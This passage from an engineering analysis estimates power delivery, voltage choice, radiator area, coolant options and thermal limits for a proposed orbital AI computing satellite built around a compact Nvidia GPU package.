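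Slowing a chip usually saves more power than performance. The power that goes into switching transistors is proportional to the clock speed times the square of the voltage, and a slower chip can often run at a lower voltage. If voltage falls in step with speed, power falls with the cube of the speed. If the voltage is already as low as it can go, power falls only in proportion to speed. The real result should lie between these two cases:

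| Average supply | Share of 180 kW | Speed if voltage can fall too | Speed if voltage is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kW | 67% | 87% | 67% |
| 160 kW | 89% | 96% | 89% |
| 175 kW | 97% | 99% | 97% |

At 160 kW, the loss of 4% to 11% is tolerable. It may be smaller for inference, where a slower clock matters less because the GPUs often wait for data from memory. The June design's 120 kW would have caused a larger loss.

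SpaceX could also turn off two of the 18 compute blades. The other 64 GPUs would draw about 160 kW at the same power per GPU. The eight GPUs turned off could serve as spares in case others fail, and would use almost no electricity until needed.

### What replaces the power shelves

A satellite running on direct current doesn't need power shelves, so removing them is the clearest way to save space in the package's electrical equipment. Four of Flex's shelves, each 88 by 44 by 13 cm, occupy 0.20 cubic metres, about 40% of Nvidia's volume target for the entire computer.

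Some of their work remains, and SpaceX has to fit the equipment for it into the satellite:

- **Panel regulation:** A panel's output depends on its temperature, its angle to the Sun and the voltage at which it operates. A controller continually adjusts that voltage to get the most power.
- **Battery control:** Another circuit charges the battery, limits how far it discharges and blends its power with the panels'. In its FCC filing, SpaceX says it will monitor the batteries for faults with methods similar to those on its Dragon spacecraft.
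- **Voltage conversion:** If the computer keeps the standard trays' input, converters have to deliver a steady supply of about 50 volts.
- **Fault protection:** A short circuit in one blade must not bring down the others. Alternating current drops to zero 100 or 120 times a second, which helps to extinguish an electric arc. Direct current doesn't, so breakers for it have to be more elaborate.

The conversion equipment takes up space and gives off heat. At 200 kW, every 1% lost in conversion adds 2 kW of heat for the radiators to shed and requires another 8 square metres of solar panel. SpaceX will also want spare converters in case one fails. The rocket has to lift all the converters, even if they sit outside the computer and so may not count toward Nvidia's mass and volume targets.

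### 50 volts or 800

Current equals power divided by voltage, so 200 kW requires 4,000 amperes at 50 volts but 250 at 800 volts. Loss in a given conductor rises with the square of the current, so it would be 256 times as high at 50 volts, and designers compensate with thicker copper. The table assumes an illustrative 4 amperes per square millimetre of copper at either voltage, and its weights and losses include the return conductor.

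| | 50 V | 800 V |
|---|---|---|
| Current for 200 kW | 4,000 A | 250 A |
| Copper per metre of distance | 18 kg | 1.1 kg |
| Loss per metre of distance | 550 W | 34 W |

Distance is the main problem at 50 volts. The outer ends of AI1's panels are about 35 m from the center of the satellite, so the power travels about 17 m on average. At 50 volts, the copper for that distance would weigh more than 300 kg and waste nearly 10 kW. At 800 volts, it would weigh about 20 kg and waste 0.6 kW. SpaceX will therefore almost certainly bring the power in at a higher voltage and convert it close to the computer.

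A compact box needs less copper for this last stretch. A busbar running the full 2.1 m height of the standard rack would weigh about 38 kg at these values, while one along the 88 cm side of a 9U box would weigh 16 kg. The 22 kg saving is small next to the rest of the satellite, but a low, wide box also lets engineers put the converters beside the blades. Each metre between them would add 18 kg of copper.

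Nvidia is moving its data centers to 800 volts for similar reasons. In October 2025, it wrote that the change lets the same copper carry over 150% more power and avoids the need for 200 kg of copper busbars in a single rack. The 150% figure probably compares 800 volts with the alternating current that now feeds the racks, because going from 54 to 800 volts at the same current would carry about 15 times as much power. The 200 kg figure is for the Kyber generation, whose racks draw far more power than an NVL72. Still, a busbar that heavy would equal 40% of Kyber Galaxy's half-ton mass.

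At high voltage, the thin plasma in low orbit can set off arcs between exposed conductors, and so can gas escaping from nearby materials. The main solar arrays of the International Space Station operate at about 160 volts. At that voltage, AI1's panel wiring would weigh about 100 kg and lose 3 kW, which is acceptable though far from ideal. SpaceX could use a higher voltage by insulating the conductors carefully.

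Neither company appears to have published a supply voltage for Kessel or Kyber Galaxy. If the blades keep the standard NVL72's power circuits, a supply of about 50 volts is more likely. An 800-volt input would suit the wiring better and match Nvidia's plans for Kyber, but each blade would need another conversion stage, which would take up space inside the box.

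## Cooling the package in orbit

The satellite has to shed heat as fast as the computer produces it. As in the standard rack, a pumped liquid carries the heat away from the chips. The liquid then flows through radiators, large panels that emit the heat as infrared radiation, whereas the standard rack's liquid passes its heat to a building's water.

### Why radiation is the only way out

A hot object on Earth cools mostly by warming the air or water that touches it. A satellite 600 km up has almost nothing around it to warm, so it cools by radiation, which needs no surrounding material. Evaporating a liquid would also remove heat, but the satellite would lose the liquid for good. ITdaily's *Nvidia wants to launch Vera Rubin into space* rules out evaporation, which is right for a computer that runs for years, because at 200 kW the satellite would boil off about 7 tons of water a day.

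On Earth, air carries a little heat away from small parts such as capacitors, even in a tray without fans. In the vacuum of orbit, each of these parts needs a solid path to conduct its heat to a cold plate, unless SpaceX seals gas inside the box.

Heat flows only from hot to cold, so the radiator has to be cooler than the chips. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, lists where the temperature drops between the two: inside the chip's package, across the cold plate, along the coolant loop and within the radiator panel. A radiator at 77°C already leaves little room for these drops, because processors become less efficient and wear out sooner when they run hot.

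### How large the radiators must be

The power that a surface radiates follows the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

P = ε × σ × A × T⁴

P is the power in watts, A the surface area in square metres and T the temperature in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). The constant σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. The emissivity ε is 1 for a perfect emitter and about 0.9 for a good radiator coating.

Nvidia's limit for coolant entering the rack is 45°C, and analysts expect it to leave at up to 65°C, so it averages about 55°C. If the panel's surface is 8 degrees cooler than the liquid inside, it averages 47°C, or 320 K. Each face then sheds

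0.9 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 320⁴ ≈ 535 W per square metre,

and a panel that radiates from both faces sheds 1,070 W.

This assumes the panel has only cold, empty space around it. In low orbit, the Earth fills much of the sky and emits infrared radiation. Turyshev subtracts the heat a radiator absorbs from the heat it emits. For a panel 600 km up that stays edge-on to both the Sun and the Earth, the Earth adds about 54 W per square metre on each face. The table gives the area of a two-sided panel with and without the heat from the Earth.

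| Heat to shed | 320 K, empty space | 320 K, near Earth | 340 K, empty space | 340 K, near Earth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 kW (June average) | 112 m² | 125 m² | 88 m² | 96 m² |
| 160 kW (July average) | 150 m² | 166 m² | 117 m² | 127 m² |
| 250 kW (July peak) | 234 m² | 260 m² | 183 m² | 199 m² |

Direct sunlight would do more harm. A fresh white coating absorbs roughly 15% of it, or about 200 W per square metre if one face of the radiator points straight at the Sun. Rejecting 160 kW would then take 211 square metres of radiator instead of 166, and more as the coating darkens with age. SpaceX therefore has good reason to keep the radiators edge-on to the Sun.

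A hotter radiator can be smaller, but 340 K is hard to reach. The coolant would have to enter the computer at about 65°C, 20 degrees above Nvidia's limit. A heat pump between the computer and the radiator could raise the temperature, but it might use electricity equal to 15% of the heat it moved. For 250 kW of heat, the radiator could be about 30 square metres smaller, but the solar panels would have to be 150 square metres larger.

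Even a perfect surface would reduce the area of a radiator that already has an emissivity of 0.9 by only 10%. Fraunhofer's *Efficiently Cooling Satellite Components in Space* (2026) describes a German research team that uses lasers to roughen metal so that it radiates more heat. This helps bare metal much more, because bare metal is a poor emitter.

SpaceX's June design had up to 110 square metres of radiator for an average of 120 kW, close to the 112 square metres in the table. SpaceX therefore appears to count each panel's area once and radiate heat from both faces. If the 110 square metres included both faces, the surface would have to be at 109°C, far hotter than the coolant. Allowing for heat from the Earth, the June radiators were about 10% too small for Nvidia's coolant limit, but SpaceX could make up the shortfall with slightly warmer coolant.

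The same radiators are too small for the July design. They would have to average 79°C to shed 160 kW, and they would reach 118°C at 250 kW.

The areas in the table are probably too low. Turyshev's base case for a one-megawatt computer has 2,500 square metres of radiating surface, which scales to 200 square metres of two-sided panel for 160 kW. That base case allows for power used by the rest of the satellite and for structures that block part of the panel's view of space.

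None of these calculations includes the computer's size. A 9U box that meets Nvidia's volume target has a surface area of about 4.4 square metres. At 320 K it would radiate roughly 2.4 kW, about 1% of the heat the computer produces. The larger standard cabinet would radiate about 5 kW, so making the computer smaller slightly increases the work left for the radiators. Cefalo (2026) complains in *Thermodynamics Does Not Care About Your Form Factor* that spacecraft teams often ask very late where the heat will go. A compact computer makes that mistake easier because the hard part of the design seems to be finished.

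### What the 9U package changes

The package changes how heat gets from the chips to the radiators. Nvidia's volume target implies about 390 kW of heat per cubic metre at a 200 kW load, three times the density of the standard rack. This makes it harder to fit the pipes between the chips. Each chip is no harder to cool, since it produces the same heat and can use the same cold plate.

The flow of coolant depends on the heat and on how much the liquid warms as it passes through. Water absorbs 4.19 kilojoules per kilogram for each degree, so 200 kW with a 10-degree rise takes

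200 ÷ (4.19 × 10) ≈ 4.8 kg per second.

A 20-degree rise, such as from 45 to 65°C, halves the required flow from 4.8 to 2.4 kg per second. This cuts pumping power by far more than half, because pressure loss grows roughly with the square of the flow. With pumps that are 50% efficient and a pressure loss of two bar at the full flow, pumping power drops from about 1.9 kW to about 0.24 kW. But the liquid cooling the chips is then warmer, so Turyshev treats pumping power and chip temperature as a trade-off.

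The manifolds, the pipes that divide the flow among the blades, could be about 0.9 m long in a 9U box, compared with 2.1 m in a standard rack. They may also have to be narrower because there is less room. Reducing a pipe's bore from 5 to 4 cm roughly triples the pressure loss per metre, but because the pipes are shorter, the total loss rises by only about 30%.

Two manifold pipes with a 5 cm bore would hold about 3.5 litres in the 9U box, compared with 8 in the standard rack, because they are shorter. This reduction is small relative to the total, since most of the liquid is in the radiators. A 166-square-metre panel with 1 cm tubes spaced 20 cm apart holds about 65 litres, and the pipes leading to it add to that.

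### Coolant without gravity

A pump moves liquid through a closed loop as well in orbit as on the ground, and the main difference is how bubbles behave. On the ground they rise to a high point, where a vent can release them. In orbit they drift with the flow and can collect in a cold plate's narrow channels, where they keep liquid away from the metal and the chip can overheat. They can also stop a pump from moving the liquid. Engineers remove dissolved gas from the liquid before filling the loop, and keep the loop under pressure so that new bubbles are less likely to form.

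The loop also needs room for the liquid to expand, because water takes up over 1% more space at 55°C than at 20°C. A data center can use a tank with gas above the liquid. In weightlessness the gas and liquid would mix, so spacecraft use a tank with a flexible metal bellows that separates them.

Warm liquid doesn't rise in orbit either. If the flow stops in one branch, natural circulation won't carry away any of the heat there.

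A coolant that boils in the cold plates and condenses in the radiators would need much less flow than one that stays liquid. Ammonia absorbs about a megajoule per kilogram as it boils, so removing 200 kW would take only 0.2 kg per second. But vapor and liquid don't separate on their own without gravity, and a cold plate that receives only vapor cools very little. Turyshev notes that such systems are more complex and their faults harder to manage. *Nvidia Would Rather Blast Its GPUs Into Space* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes the phrase "liquid-cooling loops" from Nvidia's announcement, which could apply whether or not the coolant boils.

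### Which liquids survive a cold radiator

A radiator keeps emitting heat after the computer stops producing it. Heated only by the Earth, a panel edge-on to the Sun and the Earth would eventually cool to about −93°C. Any water in its tubes would freeze, expanding by about 9%, and could burst them.

*Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes a water loop and argues that constant sunlight will keep it from freezing. The water can stay liquid only while the computer is running or if the radiator gets plenty of sunlight. A panel edge-on to the Sun gets almost none. Sunlight and the Earth's heat alone would keep a white panel at only about −38°C, even if it faced the Sun directly.

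The table below shows how long several coolants would stay liquid in an edge-on panel that starts at 47°C and suddenly stops receiving heat from the computer. The panel weighs 5 kg per square metre.

| Coolant | Freezing point | Time to reach it | Flow for 200 kW and a 10-degree rise | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0°C | 7 minutes | 4.8 kg/s | Can burst tubes |
| Half water, half propylene glycol | −34°C | 18 minutes | 5.5 kg/s | Thickens in the cold |
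| Ammonia | −78°C | About an hour | 4 kg/s | Toxic, about 20 bar at 50°C, attacks copper |
| Fluorinated liquid | About −90°C | Hours | 18 kg/s | Heavy, carries little heat |

In the shadow season, AI1 could spend up to 21 minutes of each orbit in darkness. Letting the computer idle then would save a lot of battery mass, but a water-filled radiator would freeze before the satellite returned to sunlight. Heaters would be impractical because keeping 166 square metres of panel at 0°C takes about 76 kW. SpaceX could instead keep the computer running at reduced power or use a coolant that stays liquid.

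The International Space Station uses two sets of cooling loops, with water inside the cabin and ammonia outside. A similar arrangement would suit a computing satellite because Nvidia's cold plates could keep their usual coolant. It requires a heat exchanger between the loops, where the temperature drops by a few degrees. If this made the radiator run 5 degrees cooler, the radiator would need about 7% more area.

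### Leaks and pump failures

Small meteoroids and pieces of debris can puncture a radiator tube. Turyshev gives the chance of no punctures as e^(−φAT), where φ is the number of punctures per square metre per year, A the exposed area and T the time in years. At an illustrative rate of one puncture a year for every 1,000 square metres, a 166-square-metre radiator would have a 44% chance of going five years without a puncture.

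At two bar, a 1 mm hole would drain the radiator's 65 litres of water in about two hours. If all the tubes were on one loop, the computer would lose its cooling. Turyshev therefore recommends dividing a large radiator into sections that valves can isolate. If one section in ten failed, the computer could still run at about 90% power, or at full power with the other sections about 8 degrees hotter. The valves, sensors and duplicate pipes add mass.

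A leak inside the computer is worse, because escaping vapor could cause arcs between electrical contacts and the liquid could freeze on the boards as it evaporates. The blades are packed closely together, so a leak from one is more likely to reach its neighbors.

A pump failure leaves much less time to respond than a leak. Suppose a GPU drawing 2,000 watts has a half-kilogram copper cold plate with 50 grams of water in it. When the flow stops, the plate and water heat up by about 5 degrees a second. The chip has to slow down or shut off almost at once, and a spare pump must start automatically. In 2010, an ammonia pump on the space station failed, shutting down half of the station's external cooling. Astronauts needed three spacewalks to replace it. SpaceX will have to rely on spare pumps that are already connected.

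### The dispute over cooling in orbit

In March 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company still had to work out how to cool computers in a vacuum, because "in space, there's no convection, there's just radiation," The Jerusalem Post reported. ITdaily called radiation inefficient, pointing to the space station's immense radiators, and concluded that Vera Rubin could hardly count as ready for space until Nvidia had a solution.

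Calling radiators "inefficient" is only partly fair. A fan blowing air over a metal surface 20 degrees warmer than the air might remove 1,000 W per square metre, about twice what a radiator face sheds at 320 K. Air's greater advantage is that engineers can pack hundreds of thin fins into a small space and blow air between them. Radiator panels packed that closely would mostly heat one another, so they have to be spread out however compact the computer is.

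The space station gives skeptics a stronger argument. Its main radiators shed about 70 kW from roughly 480 square metres, or nearly 150 W per square metre. AI1's June figures imply about 1,090 W per square metre, more than seven times the station's rate. Temperature explains part of the gap. The station's radiators run near or below freezing, and a panel at 320 K sheds a little more than twice as much heat as one at 270 K. The station's designers also had to allow for changing Sun angles, uneven panel heating and a long service life. SpaceX has an easier orbit but will need some of the same margin.

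Radiator mass is also a concern. Turyshev gives 2 to 10 kg per square metre, including structure and protection against punctures, so 166 square metres would weigh between 0.3 and 1.7 tons. The high end is over three times the half-ton mass of the computer, Kyber Galaxy, and would be most of the satellite's estimated 2.3 tons at the July average. *Tether-Based Architecture* describes a water-cooled design with a 6-square-metre radiator that weighs 5 kg and sheds 2 kW. That is less than 1 kg per square metre, which looks optimistic for a panel that has to survive punctures.

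NVIDIA now lists radiative cooling among the advantages of orbit, and the December announcement describes deployable radiators. But according to its product page, NVIDIA leaves the cooling to its partners, so SpaceX is now largely responsible for solving the problem Huang described in March. Musk's statement in the press release doesn't mention cooling, so SpaceX's most specific public cooling plan is still the 110 square metres of liquid-filled radiator in its June design.

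TechSpot finds it hard to judge the radiators because Nvidia hasn't disclosed Kyber Galaxy's power draw. But the satellite's power figures imply radiators of about 130 to 310 square metres, depending on the temperature, the load and the allowance for other equipment. The satellite's solar panels cover 640 to 1,000 square metres. Radiators of this size are large but physically possible. The same conclusion follows from Turyshev, who treats heat as one of the main influences on a satellite's design and not as a barrier to building it.

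*Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* (2026) suggests putting the radiators on the shaded side of the solar panels instead of building them separately. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes spreading the chips across the panels as well. Each panel would shed about 370 W per square metre from its back at 20 to 30°C, without pumps. At that rate, shedding 160 kW would take about 430 square metres, which would fit behind AI1's solar panels.

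This approach doesn't work well with an NVL72. Spreading 72 GPUs over hundreds of square metres would put them many metres apart, too far for NVLink's copper connections. SpaceX could keep the GPUs together and pump their heat to the backs of the solar panels, but it would need long pipes, plus insulation between the radiators and the hot solar cells. Kyber Galaxy's compact layout allows fast links between GPUs but requires a more demanding cooling system.

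Supporters can also overstate the benefits of radiative cooling. *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications* cites an estimate that cooling takes 58% of the energy in data centers on the ground. That figure can't be true of a data center full of Vera Rubin racks. In Nvidia's example of 40,000 GPUs in a 100-megawatt data center, the GPUs alone may use up to 72 megawatts in the power-saving mode, so cooling could take at most 28% of the power. In orbit, pumps might use about 1%, but the saving is modest for a satellite that must carry its whole cooling system.

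### How long a peak can last

AI1's computer is meant to draw 160 kW on average and about 250 kW at peak. If SpaceX sizes the radiators for the average, they can't shed the extra heat of a peak, about 90 kW, at first, so it warms the coolant, the panels and the computer.

A system with 166 square metres of radiator weighing 5 kg per square metre, 100 kg of water and a half-ton computer would absorb about 1.5 megajoules for each degree it warms. At 250 kW it would warm by 10 degrees in about three minutes and by 20 degrees in just under eight. The rise slows because hotter radiators shed more heat, and the temperature would level off about 34 degrees above the starting point.

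The battery could support the same peak for about 47 minutes. As GeekRadar points out, a satellite can have enough electricity for a heavy job and still have to slow down because of heat. Even three minutes may be too long unless the computer had been running below its average load beforehand, since the average load already brings the coolant to Nvidia's 45°C limit in this example.

SpaceX could store the extra heat in wax, which absorbs about 200 kilojoules per kilogram as it melts. A ten-minute peak would require 270 kg of wax, and a 47-minute peak nearly 1.3 tons. Radiators large enough to shed 250 kW continuously would add 94 square metres, or about 470 kg at the same weight per square metre. For peaks longer than about 17 minutes, the larger radiators would add less weight than the wax.

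Software could reduce the need for either. *AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) calls heat a hidden limit on computing in orbit and recommends scheduling work according to a satellite's current temperature and how much heat it will soon be able to shed. SpaceX could send a burst of requests to a satellite that has been running cool while hotter ones cool down. This suits inference, where one satellite can often take over from another, but long training runs would need radiators sized for full power.
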